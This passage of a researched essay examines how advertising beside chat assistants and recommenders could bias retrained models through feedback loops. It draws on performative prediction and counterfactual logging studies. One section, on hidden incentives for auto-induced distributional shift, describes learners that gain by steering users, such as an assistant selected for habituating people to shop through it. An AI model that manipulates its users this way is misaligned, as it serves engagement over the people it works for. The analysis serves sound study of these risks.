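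In one version, the researchers trained each algorithm once, after 50 rounds without recommendations, and then observed 50 more. In the other, they trained it after ten rounds and again in each of the remaining 90, using all the data so far. They measured how many choices similar users had in common, compared with users who received ideal recommendations. After a single training, users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to that level. With repeated training, every algorithm except random recommendation made users' choices increasingly alike, without a matching gain in how much users valued them. The users who got the least value had generally become the most similar to their nearest neighbours.

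This is the most direct evidence here that repetition matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The repeatedly trained algorithms started with a fifth as much data from before the recommendations began. The algorithms trained only once couldn't recommend items added after their training, and no user chose the same item twice, so their influence may have faded because they ran out of good suggestions.

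Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They simulated 20 rounds in which users picked films from their recommendations and the system trained on the results. With all three algorithms they tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round. The loop also changed women's recorded tastes more than men's. Women were 28 per cent of the users, and their profiles moved towards those of the male majority.

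Mansoury and colleagues also derived a formula for how fast the data change. In each round, the average popularity of the films in the data rises by:

Kθ / (|D| + K)

Here |D| is the number of ratings already in the data, K is the number added, and θ (theta) is how much more popular the recommended films are than those in the data. If each of the 6,040 users added one film to the million existing ratings, K/(|D| + K) would be about 0.6 per cent. The popularity of films in the data would then rise by only about 0.6 per cent of θ in that round, so a large stock of older data slows the loop considerably.

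The formula assumes that θ is positive in every round, so it explains how a bias would accumulate but doesn't prove that it must. The simulated users also chose films only by their position in the list, so they could not counteract the bias by ignoring a popular film they disliked, as real people can. Mansoury and colleagues also point out that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

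Users' actual tastes could change as well. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item shifts each time the item appears. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it started, and that under stricter conditions it never comes back.

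The researchers then simulated a system that showed five items at a time, and compared five methods of choosing them. With every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items. This happened faster when the system had perfect information about the user's interests than when it had to learn them by trial and error, so more accurate predictions did not prevent the narrowing. A steady supply of new items could prevent it by limiting how often any one item appeared.

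These results depend on people becoming more interested in something as they see more of it. That is more plausible for music or political news than for luggage, since most people stop looking at suitcases after they buy one.

### Loops between separate systems

In these simulations, a single system influences its own future training data, whereas ChatGPT has separate systems for advertisements and answers. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper by Google researchers, describes how separate systems can still affect each other. In its example, one system selects the products on a web page and another selects related reviews. If the first system improves, people may click more or less on the reviews, which changes the second system's data even though nobody connected the two.

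Sculley and colleagues called this a hidden feedback loop. In ChatGPT, advertisements could influence the ratings used to train the chat model, and the trained model's answers could then change which advertisements the advertising system chooses. Sculley and colleagues did not measure how strong such loops are, but they warned that a loop is harder to detect when it works gradually, as it may when a company rarely updates its models.

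Measurements of a feedback loop come from Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. Its app's home page has a feed called Guess What You Like, with three advertised products among hundreds of recommended ones. The advertising system considers sellers' bids and the recommendation system does not, but both train on the same records of what shoppers click and buy.

*Learning to Advertise for Organic Traffic Maximization in E-Commerce Product Feeds* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2019) tracked 1,000 products through an advertising campaign. Most of the researchers worked at Alibaba, which owns Taobao. They chose products whose unpaid traffic, meaning how often the recommendation system showed them, had been steady for the three days before the campaign. During the campaign, unpaid traffic rose for 724 of the products, and by more than half for 462 of them. It fell by more than 10 per cent for 203.

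The effect often lasted after the advertising stopped. Unpaid traffic then fell by more than 10 per cent for 302 of the 1,000 products, but 171 of these still had more than before the campaign. For another 601, unpaid traffic kept rising.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold. A new product needs a certain amount of exposure to get the clicks that lead the recommendation system to show it more. Below that level, the system gradually stops showing it. Advertising can raise the product's exposure above the threshold, and shoppers' reactions to the unpaid listing then keep it there. Weaker products lose their unpaid traffic when the advertising ends.

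If this explanation is right, a bias can persist after its cause is gone. But the counts cover the same products before, during and after advertising, with no comparison group of similar products that were not advertised. A seller might start a campaign just as the price drops or the season begins, so the product's unpaid traffic might have risen without the advertising.

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a test that randomly assigned 1,305 products to either Taobao's existing ad-bidding method or a new one designed to win unpaid traffic. Before the new method went live on 22 September 2018, neither group had a consistent advantage. Two days later, unpaid traffic had grown by 16 to 47 percentage points more with the new method, depending on the products' initial traffic. A second test in January 2019 was much noisier, and in one category the gap swung from −149 to +141 points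 in a day. It seems safe to conclude that paid placement can affect unpaid recommendations, but the size of the effect is unclear. The test also compared two ways of advertising rather than advertising with no advertising.

Unpaid traffic apparently depended more on which shoppers saw an advertisement than on how many did. In an experiment that replayed Taobao's records, raising every bid to the maximum gained about 520,000 extra advertising views but only 89,000 extra unpaid views. The new method gained fewer advertising views (196,000) but more unpaid ones (258,000).

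Alibaba went on to use the method in its advertising system, so on that side, at least, the effect was no longer unintended.

### Sponsored sales and unpaid ranking on Amazon

Amazon could have a similar loop. *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024), which uses data on more than a million Amazon searches, reports that Amazon's unpaid search results depend partly on how well a product sells. It also finds that a product's position in the results affects its sales. If Amazon counts sales from sponsored listings when it ranks unpaid results, a seller who pays for a better position now could get a better unpaid position later.

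Sellers' advisers believe that sales from advertisements improve a product's unpaid ranking on Amazon. A marketing director told Practical Ecommerce that paying for Google advertisements doesn't affect a company's unpaid ranking on Google, but that sales are one of the biggest factors in ranking on Amazon. Amazon tells sellers that weekly orders rise by an average of 31 per cent after they launch a Sponsored Products campaign. That figure comes from a sales page and compares sellers with their own past, so it may include growth that had other causes. Amazon keeps the details of its ranking secret, and neither source shows that it counts sponsored sales in the same way as others. Yu's main model holds the unpaid rankings fixed when it removes advertising, so it doesn't show whether advertising affects them.

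Advertising can also distort the sales records of products that don't advertise. *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* reports an experiment in which an unnamed shopping platform hid all search advertisements from 3 per cent of its visitors. In the experiment, the advertisements took sales from unpaid listings and reduced total purchases. A company that deleted every sponsored sale from its records would still underestimate how well the other products would have sold without the advertisements.

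However, shoppers may be wary of advertised products. *Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings?* reports a field study in which users of a mobile app preferred a product's unpaid listing to its sponsored listing when both appeared in the same position near the top of the list. Further down, they had no preference. A model trained on those clicks without the "sponsored" labels would underrate the advertised product. Similarly, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers that recommend a suitcase whose advertisements irritate people.

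A loop that helps advertisers could improve the results. *Designing an Online Retail Marketplace* starts from the premise that sellers know things about their products that the platform does not, so a seller's willingness to pay for exposure may be useful evidence about a new product. Yu found that advertising tended to be more beneficial in markets with newer products. But Yu also found that the top sponsored products cost 16 per cent more than comparable unpaid ones and that sponsored products were less valuable to buyers on average. Promoting them permanently because of their sponsored sales would usually leave shoppers worse off.

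Companies can also deliberately favour revenue in unpaid results. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's product search had begun using proxies for profitability, which Amazon denied. *Monetizing Online Marketplaces* modelled another marketplace and found that profit increased most, by 181 per cent, when the platform auctioned the top five positions and sorted the rest by expected sales revenue. This is evidence that platforms have a motive to favour revenue, but not that Amazon did so. If the newspaper was right, the bias began with a decision rather than a feedback loop, but later models could still have learned from the resulting sales.

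### Field evidence against runaway loops

Studies of real users have produced less consistent results than simulations. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. This agrees with the simulations, but the study also raised the possibility that people's interests narrow naturally. Jiang and colleagues also cite three studies of online news that found evidence against echo chambers, and a study of Facebook in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. They conclude that a recommender can speed up or slow down a change in someone's interests, but that the outcome depends on how those interests develop.

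This is a good reason to doubt that retraining always narrows what people see, but a weaker reason to doubt a commercial bias, because varied recommendations can still be biased. For example, a shop could show a customer suitcases from 30 makers and still put the advertisers' products first.

An experiment at Flipkart, an Indian marketplace, is more relevant to advertising. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers divided about 1.2 million users into three groups for eight days and varied the number and position of advertisements, which made up 16 to 26 per cent of search results. One of the researchers concluded that such platforms could earn more from advertising without affecting sellers or the shopper's experience.

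The Flipkart experiment and the one that hid advertisements from 3 per cent of visitors may both have missed any effect of retraining. If all the users received rankings from the same model, as seems likely, any bias that the model learned from one group would have reached the others. Comparing the groups would then measure the effect of advertisements on the people who see them, but not on the next model. A holdout group of ChatGPT users without advertisements would have the same limitation unless OpenAI trained a separate model on their conversations.

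Some feedback loops correct themselves. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts self-fulfilling loops with self-negating ones, such as when a prediction that a patient will return to hospital prompts care that prevents the return. An assistant's undeserved preference for a suitcase could also be self-negating if more people bought the suitcase, its wheels fell off, and they complained to the assistant. But they would have to come back months later to complain, whereas the rating that favoured the suitcase took a second to give.

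### Where assistants differ

An assistant has the same basic exposure problem as a recommender. If it names three suitcases, the log contains reactions to those three and no others. But a recommender usually scores items in a fixed catalogue, and a click is evidence about one of them. An assistant writes its answer from scratch, and a thumbs-up applies to the whole answer, including the tone, the length and the advice about wheels, so it is much weaker evidence about any one brand. Users can also add products to the log by asking about suitcases the assistant didn't mention.

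Companies also retrain recommenders more often than chat models. Taobao's recommendation model learned from several days of shoppers' behaviour at a time, so an advertisement could affect unpaid traffic within days. If a company released a new chat model every three months, the 20 rounds that Mansoury and colleagues simulated would take five years. The slower pace leaves more time to find a bias, but it also makes the loop harder to notice, as Sculley and colleagues warned.

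A feedback loop can form even if the developer never trains the chat model on clicks. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that when a company keeps deploying machine-learning systems strategically, this can amount to "human-driven RL", or reinforcement learning in which people make the adjustments. A developer would be doing this if it repeatedly chose which chat model to release by how many users return.

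The greatest difference between recommender systems and AI assistants is probably the amount of other data used in training. Suppose the existing training examples about luggage recommend suitcase A half the time, and the latest model recommends it 54 per cent of the time. Under Mansoury and colleagues' formula, A's share of the recommendations in the training data rises to only 50.4 per cent if the new conversations make up 10 per cent of the combined examples, but to 54 per cent if they replace the old examples entirely.

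Text written by earlier models might not slow the loop in this way, because it could contain the same preference. The balance also depends on how much old material a company keeps. Meta's results with its characters give companies a commercial reason to favour the newest logs.

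## Whether repeated retraining removes the bias or enlarges it

A large stock of old examples slows a feedback loop but doesn't determine its outcome. A slight preference for one suitcase could fade over successive models, stay the same or grow. The most relevant theory is performative prediction, which studies models whose deployment changes the data they predict. It suggests that retraining removes a one-time mistake but keeps one whose cause remains.

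### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the theory in *Performative Prediction*. In their leading example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the outcomes, the new data seem to confirm the prediction.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. Optimality is much harder to check, because the company has no data from models it never released.

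The stable prediction and the optimal prediction can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, plus a tenth of the amount by which the model's prediction exceeds 50 per cent. The stable prediction is 72.2 per cent, because the coin then lands heads 72.2 per cent of the time. The optimal prediction is 75 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5 per cent of the time. The average squared error is lower because the higher prediction makes the coin more predictable, which more than offsets the slight inaccuracy.

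Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ / L

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data shift for a given change in the model's parameters. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. If γ is small, many different models fit almost equally well, and a slight change in the data can move the best one a long way. L measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the data or the parameters change. (The paper calls it β, but β has another meaning below.) Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εL/γ, so if this ratio is one half, the distance at least halves each time.

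Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. With each retraining, the model's prediction then switches between 1 and 0 forever.

Modern language models don't meet the condition on γ, because the error of a neural network doesn't curve upwards everywhere. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this condition with a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when a model's influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute, but a mixture of models can still be stable.

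Retraining converges more easily when some of the data don't depend on the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if at least 90 per cent of the data are independent of the model in every round, the rest can be ten times as sensitive to the model without violating the condition for convergence. This is encouraging for chat models, which learn from a great deal of data besides their users' latest reactions.

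However, a stable model can be biased. If retraining converged, an assistant's preference for a suitcase would stop changing, but it might not disappear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

### The strongest reason for optimism

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what a retrained model converges to, and gives a surprisingly encouraging answer. In this model, the average outcome for an item x is:

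αf*(x) + βh(x)

The first part, the stable signal, doesn't depend on which model the company deploys. Hardt's example is the time people spend watching a video, where f* might be the video's quality and α the strength of its effect. The second part is the influence of the deployed model, h. People watch a video for longer if the platform expects them to and displays it prominently, and β measures how strong this effect is.

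A developer who retrains by minimising squared error gets a new model equal to αf* + βh. If β is 0.5, half of any old error carries over to the next model, a quarter to the one after that, and so on. If β is 1 or more, errors don't shrink, but the developer can add a penalty, δ, for large predictions. Each new model is then (αf* + βh)/(1 + δ), and retraining converges whenever β is between 0 and 1 + δ. It settles at:

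α / (1 + δ − β) × f*

The predictions are a multiple of the stable signal, so they rank the items correctly even if their size is wrong. If β is 3, for example, the model has three times the influence its previous prediction would warrant, yet a penalty of 6 is enough for retraining to converge to the right ranking. Hardt also proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round works for any positive β, so the developer doesn't need to know how strong the influence is.

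The best argument that repeated retraining would correct an assistant's bias by itself comes from Hardt, whose conclusion gives the example of clicks that depend 90 per cent on a platform's ranking and only 10 per cent on quality. Hardt predicts that retraining would still eventually settle on quality, but this could take years. If 90 per cent of an error survives each round, the error takes 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size, or five and a half years with a new model every three months.

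The result also assumes that the developer has enough data to find the best prediction for every item. When β differs between items, the final ranking may no longer match the stable signal.

### When the advertising persists

Hardt doesn't discuss advertisements beside an assistant's answers, but one extra term is enough to include them in the model. The following extension and its numbers are illustrative.

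Suppose two suitcases both have a quality of 1, and h is the score that the assistant's model gives each of them. In every round, advertisements raise users' reactions to the first suitcase by a constant, c, of 0.1. Let β be 0.5 for both, with no penalty. The scores stop changing when:

h = quality + c + βh

which gives:

h = (quality + c) / (1 − β)

Advertised suitcase: (1 + 0.1) / (1 − 0.5) = 2.2

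Rival: 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.0

Like quality, the advertising doesn't depend on which model the company deploys, so it is part of the stable signal and retraining preserves it. The advertised suitcase keeps its 10 per cent lead, while the absolute gap doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If the rival were slightly better, with a quality of 1.05, its score would settle at 2.1 and it would still rank second.

The gap is larger if the model has more influence on reactions to the advertised suitcase. This seems plausible, since users may be especially likely to respond when they see a recommendation and a matching advertisement together. If β is 0.6 for that suitcase alone, its score settles at 1.1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.75. Most of its lead comes from the difference in β, because the score would be 2.5 even if c were zero. The rival would need a quality above 1.375 to overtake it.

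A single mistake, by contrast, fades with retraining. If one bad batch of ratings raises a suitcase's score by 0.1 and the cause then disappears, the error halves each round, leaving about 0.003 after five rounds (0.1 × 0.5⁵).

| Rounds of retraining | One-time error of 0.1 | Constant advertising, β = 0.5 | Constant advertising, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.100 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 2.050 | 2.100 | 2.300 |
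| 2 | 2.025 | 2.150 | 2.480 |
| 3 | 2.013 | 2.175 | 2.588 |
| 4 | 2.006 | 2.188 | 2.653 |
| 5 | 2.003 | 2.194 | 2.692 |
| Eventually | 2.000 | 2.200 | 2.750 |

*Scores of the affected suitcase. Its rival stays at 2.000 throughout.*

A penalty on large predictions only partly helps. With δ at 0.5, the advertised suitcase in the last column would settle at 1.22 and its rival at 1.00, so the lead would fall from 37.5 to 22 per cent. A heavier penalty would bring the lead closer to 10 per cent but never below, because it weakens the model's influence but not the direct effect of the advertising.

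These calculations also imply that the bias would fade if the advertising stopped. On Taobao, many products kept their extra unpaid traffic after a campaign, perhaps because they had crossed a threshold of exposure. Hardt's main model has no such threshold, so it may overestimate how quickly an assistant's bias toward a former advertiser would fade.

### Predicting reactions and selecting for them

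Unlike Hardt's model, which learns to predict a reaction, an assistant trained on preferences learns to give the answers that get a favorable reaction, so small advantages can accumulate over repeated retraining.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets that can train later models. Ferbach and colleagues assume that users are more likely to choose a picture with a higher score, called its reward. They prove that if each new model trains only on the chosen pictures, the average reward rises towards the highest available, and all pictures with a lower reward gradually disappear.

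They also find that when users choose from a very large number of options, t rounds of this process have the same effect as one round of reward training with a penalty weight of 1/t. In the earlier example of two equally good suitcases, 10 rounds would therefore raise the advertised one's share from 50 to 83 per cent, and 20 rounds to 96 per cent. This assumes that the advertising keeps the gap between the two suitcases' scores constant.

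Adding some data from a fixed source in every round of retraining limits the drift, but the average reward still ends up higher than in that source. If advertising contributed to the reward, some of its effect would remain.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on ten kinds of picture, with simulated users whose preferences also changed, moving slowly towards whatever the model produced. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

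When 90 per cent of each round's training data came from the original, evenly balanced pictures, however, all ten kinds stayed close to their original shares, whichever one the users had preferred. The initial preference was extreme, since the formula gave an aeroplane about 148 times the weight of any other picture, so a mild preference should be easier to contain. The shares also stayed stable with far less original data than the paper's mathematical guarantee requires. At these settings, the guarantee applies only if less than one part in a billion of the training data comes from the model.

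Experiments with language models suggest that whether retraining amplifies a bias depends heavily on the training method. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that training a fresh model to imitate its predecessor's outputs usually didn't amplify a trait, because each copy lost some of it. Continued training with direct preference optimization could amplify a trait, but this stopped when the researchers restarted from the initial model in each cycle. The paper warns that amplification can easily occur if a provider keeps updating a model on user feedback that rewards a trait. However, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wang et al. (2025) in which political bias intensified over successive training cycles even when the researchers controlled for the general decline in quality known as model collapse.

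A developer could keep some of the bias from building up over repeated retraining by starting each new assistant from a model that predates the advertising. But if the latest ratings still reflected advertisements, the new assistant would learn the bias again.

### Copying a preference or exaggerating it

A model can also enlarge a bias without any reward, by always giving the most common answer. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose the pictures don't show which job each woman has, but the training data label two-thirds of them as nurses. A model that always gives its best guess will label every woman a nurse. If people post those labels online and a later model trains on them, the bias grows. A model that instead answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time keeps the proportion the same.

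Taori and Hashimoto derive a limit on this growth. Let m be the number of new examples that people label in each round and k the number that the model labels. If a single round of training adds a bias of at most δ (not Hardt's penalty), the total added bias never exceeds:

δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is five times δ if the model labels 80 per cent of the new examples, and twice δ if it labels half. An initial error of two percentage points could therefore grow to at most ten points in the first case and four in the second.

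Their experiments mostly supported this. In one, half the pictures in a dataset showed dogs, and the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points after 90 rounds of retraining on data that was 80 per cent model-labelled. Another used pictures of activities in which about 70 per cent of the people were women. The first model labelled 90 per cent of the people as women, and this rose to 97 per cent after 16 rounds. With an initial error this large, human labels for half the new pictures helped little, and the share still reached 95 per cent.

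They also tested GPT-2, an early language model, and counted the quotation marks in its text as a simple measure of repetitiveness. When the model picked its words partly at random, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the theoretical limit. The limit didn't hold because this search doesn't reproduce the proportions in the training data.

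Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random, which may be one reason their product recommendations change when a question is repeated. If 54 per cent of the training examples recommended one suitcase, an assistant that chose this way might recommend it about 54 per cent of the time, but one that always named the most likely suitcase would recommend it every time. Preference training pushes an assistant towards always giving the same answer by concentrating probability on the highest-scoring answers. The experiments also kept the questions the same from round to round, but a recommendation could change what people ask about next.

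### When fresh text helps

Hardt applies the stable-signal idea to language models that train on a mixture of fresh text and text from the previous model. If a fixed share, λ, comes from the previous model, the gap between the model and the fresh text after t rounds is:

λᵗ × the initial gap

Even a small share of fresh text will eventually determine what the model learns. If half the text in each round is fresh, about 3 per cent of the gap remains after five rounds, and if only 10 per cent is fresh, about 12 per cent remains after 20.

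The gap closes much more slowly if the developer keeps all the old text. If a developer adds fresh and model-generated text to a growing pool in equal amounts, the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. If only a tenth of the additions are fresh, halving the remaining gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. The large stock of old examples slows both the growth of a bias and its removal.

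In both cases, the model converges to the fresh text, whatever it contains. If 55 per cent of the recommendations in that text are for the advertised suitcase when 50 would be fair, the model will settle at 55 per cent, and adding more of the same text will only get it there faster. Hardt describes the fresh source as high-quality real data, which is a reasonable assumption when the concern is models degrading from training on their own output. For commercial bias, the assumption leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the fresh text may itself be biased.

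New conversations with users are fresh in that people wrote half of them, but advertisements may have influenced what those people asked. Web pages could have a similar problem if the people who wrote them chose products on an assistant's advice. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked a translation model's output to keep it out of later training data. A watermark could identify an assistant's own recommendations, but not a review written by someone who bought a suitcase after seeing the assistant recommend it.

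The composition of the clean data matters too. In another of Wei and colleagues' experiments, a balanced source made up half the training data, yet four less favoured kinds of picture fell from 10 per cent each to between 6 and 8 per cent. When the researchers chose a source with more of those four kinds, all of them stayed above 8 per cent, although the source made up only a third of the data. A developer could similarly add examples that recommend products from sellers who don't advertise. But it would first have to know which products the assistant was under-recommending, and by how much, or it might create a bias against advertisers.

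### Learners that gain by changing their users

In the cases so far, the model has inherited its bias passively. Even when users' tastes changed in Wei and colleagues' experiment, nothing rewarded the model for changing them. A system becomes harder to correct if it performs better by making its users easier to predict or please. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving performance steering, as opposed to learning. The optimal prediction in the coin example is a small example of steering.

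In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the training method can't detect the benefit, so that the model behaves as if the incentive didn't exist. A different training method can reveal the incentive, even if the stated goal stays the same.

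In one test, a simple program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its current reward but raised the next one. The researchers trained it to maximize only the immediate reward, and with ordinary training it defected, as expected. They then trained groups of programs side by side, regularly replacing the weakest fifth of each group with copies of the strongest. Programs in large groups often learned to cooperate, because those that had raised their own later rewards by cooperating tended to avoid being replaced.

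Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which readers became more interested in the types of article they were shown, and used the service less if they disliked the top article. With the extra round of selection, the recommenders predicted clicks more accurately, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. This faster change appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, so a test of weaker systems might miss it.

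If developers choose which candidate assistant to release by how often users return, they add a similar round of selection. This could favour a candidate that got people into the habit of shopping through it. Clean training data would not prevent this, because the selection happens after training.

The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each program between different copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier changes. A company could do something similar by frequently reassigning test users among its candidate assistants. The method worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. Optimizing only for immediate rewards is not a complete safeguard either. In three of five runs, a program trained with Q-learning, a common learning method, kept cooperating most of the time without any extra selection, because its current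 choice was correlated with its previous one.

### Estimating a model's influence

If a company knew how strongly its assistant influenced users' reactions, it could predict whether a bias would fade or grow. Hardt shows that, in the simple model, three successive versions are enough to calculate this. In the advertising example with β at 0.5, the suitcase's scores begin at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.15. The second increase is half the first, so β is 0.5. Subtracting the model's influence from the second score gives the stable signal:

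2.1 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.1

The method recovers 1.1 but can't separate it into a quality of 1 and an advertising effect of 0.1. A company that treated 1.1 as the suitcase's true quality would still favour the advertiser.

The calculation also requires β and the stable signal to stay constant. Suppose the effect of advertising grows from 0.1 to 0.15 between the second and third versions. The scores become 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Because the two increases are equal, the method gives an estimate of 1 for β, and the company would conclude that the loop never settles, even though β is 0.5. OpenAI's advertising expanded from one country to 89 in its first year, so a constant effect would be a poor assumption for ChatGPT.

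People may also take time to react. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) points out that the data may depend on the state of the population before a model's release as well as on the model. A user who has relied on an assistant for a year probably responds differently to its suitcase recommendation than a new user does. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) regards exact estimates of a model's influence as generally infeasible and recommends penalties like Hardt's as more practical. However, a penalty does not change a constant advertising effect.

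In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) train a second model to predict the outcome from both the circumstances and the first model's recorded prediction. The records are not enough if the first model always makes the same prediction in the same circumstances, because the prediction's effect on the outcome then can't be distinguished from the effect of the circumstances. They prove that the prediction's effect can sometimes be recovered when predictions are partly random, when they fall into a few distinct categories, or when the first model is more complex than the relationship between circumstances and outcomes.

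An assistant that gives different answers to the same question already provides some of this randomness. However, the method assumes that a model's predictions don't change which cases arrive later. An assistant would break that assumption if its recommendations led more people to ask about a certain brand.

A company could test for that kind of change directly. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called CheckerBoard, which temporarily replaces a model's predictions with a fixed pattern, switches the pattern at regular intervals, and checks whether certain cases become more or less common in response. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains why such a test is needed: a change in the data doesn't by itself identify its cause. For example, questions about luggage might increase because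 of an assistant's recommendations or because the summer holidays are coming.

In simulations of 100,000 cases each, the method reliably detected strong influence but often missed weak influence when the intervals were short. It gave false positives in up to 20 per cent of the runs where the model had no influence. It also became less sensitive as the researchers left more cases to the ordinary model. The developer of an assistant would face the same trade-off, because a sensitive test would require giving many users a suitcase recommendation based on the pattern instead of their request.

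## How counterfactual logging corrects biased records

To measure how strongly its recommendations influence people, a company has to give some users recommendations it wouldn't otherwise make. Measuring the influence of its advertisements is easier, because the company can withhold some at random and look at how users rate the usual answer without an advertisement beneath it.

To use these ratings, the company needs counterfactual logging, which records what the system did, what it would have done otherwise, and with what probability. This is the most promising reply to the premise that the usual corrections do not reliably remove a commercial bias. With proper randomisation and complete records, the corrected ratings are right on average, whether the bias came from confounding or mediation, but they can still be far off in any one set of logs.

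### What the company would have to record

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) worked out much of the method for the advertisements beside Bing's search results. A company can test a change by running an experiment, but this is slow and requires building the change first. With their method, the company can instead use old records to estimate how the system would have performed if the change had been in place when the data was collected. This requires that the system made some of its choices at random and logged the probability of each.

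Bing showed an advertisement above the search results only if it reached a minimum score. For five weeks, the researchers multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and recorded 22 million pages. They used the records to estimate how many advertisements, clicks and dollars other minimums would have produced. To check the estimates, they ran a separate group of pages with minimums about 18 per cent lower, and the results matched closely. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

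An assistant's log would need at least five details about each answer:

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an advertisement was eligible | Yes, on a free plan and a permitted topic | Some conversations can never carry one |
| Whether one appeared | No | The rating may include a reaction to it |
| The probability that one would appear | 90% | This determines the weight of the rating |
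| What would have appeared otherwise | An advertisement for suitcase A | This identifies comparable conversations |
| The version of the chat model | The March release | Versions may recommend A at different rates |

Without a record of the winning advertisement and the probability of withholding it, an empty space under an answer could mean either that no advertiser wanted the space or that the company withheld the advertisement. The difference matters because the correction counts an answer once if it would never have had an advertisement, but ten times if it lost its advertisement in a one-in-ten draw, since that answer also represents nine similar answers that kept theirs.

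Bottou and colleagues also made their estimates considerably more precise, using the same records, by replacing the probability of the exact scores with the probability of the visible arrangement of advertisements. Users see the advertisements on a page but not the scores that put them there, so only the probability of the arrangement matters for predicting clicks. Similarly, a user who rates an assistant's answer about luggage doesn't know what each advertiser bid, so the assistant's log would need the probability that the advertisement appeared, but not the details of the auction.

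### Ghost ads

A company can randomly keep some users or conversations free of advertisements and use this holdout group as the comparison. But many people in the group would not have seen a particular advertisement anyway, and their behaviour only adds noise. Advertisers used to deal with this by showing the holdout group a charity's advertisement in the same place. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, explain that this fails on modern platforms because they learn who clicks on what. Such a platform will show expensive shoes to fashion lovers and a sea-turtle charity to nature lovers, so the people who see one advertisement are no longer like those who see the other.

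They solved this by recording "ghost ads". When someone in the holdout group arrives, the platform runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe company. If the shoe company wins, the platform logs a ghost ad and shows the user whatever it would have shown without that company. The shoe company can then compare people who saw its ad with people in the holdout group who would have seen it.

The simulation is sometimes wrong, because a website can reject an advertisement after the auction, as ChatGPT's final check can. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran the simulated auction for both groups and compared the users in each group for whom it predicted an advertisement, whether or not one appeared. In a test with a sports retailer, 99.9 per cent of the users in the advertised group who were predicted to see the retailer's advertisement did see it, and the simulation failed to predict only 3.2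 per cent of those who saw it. The campaign raised sales by about 11 per cent. Google's display network was logging more than 100 million of these predictions a day.

With ghost ads, the holdout group usually sees another company's advertisement instead of an empty space. This is the right comparison for testing whether an assistant favours one seller, because if that seller stopped paying, another would probably take its place. To detect a general lean towards buying, the company running the assistant would have to leave the space empty, which costs more, because otherwise both groups see advertising.

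### Reweighting the two suitcases

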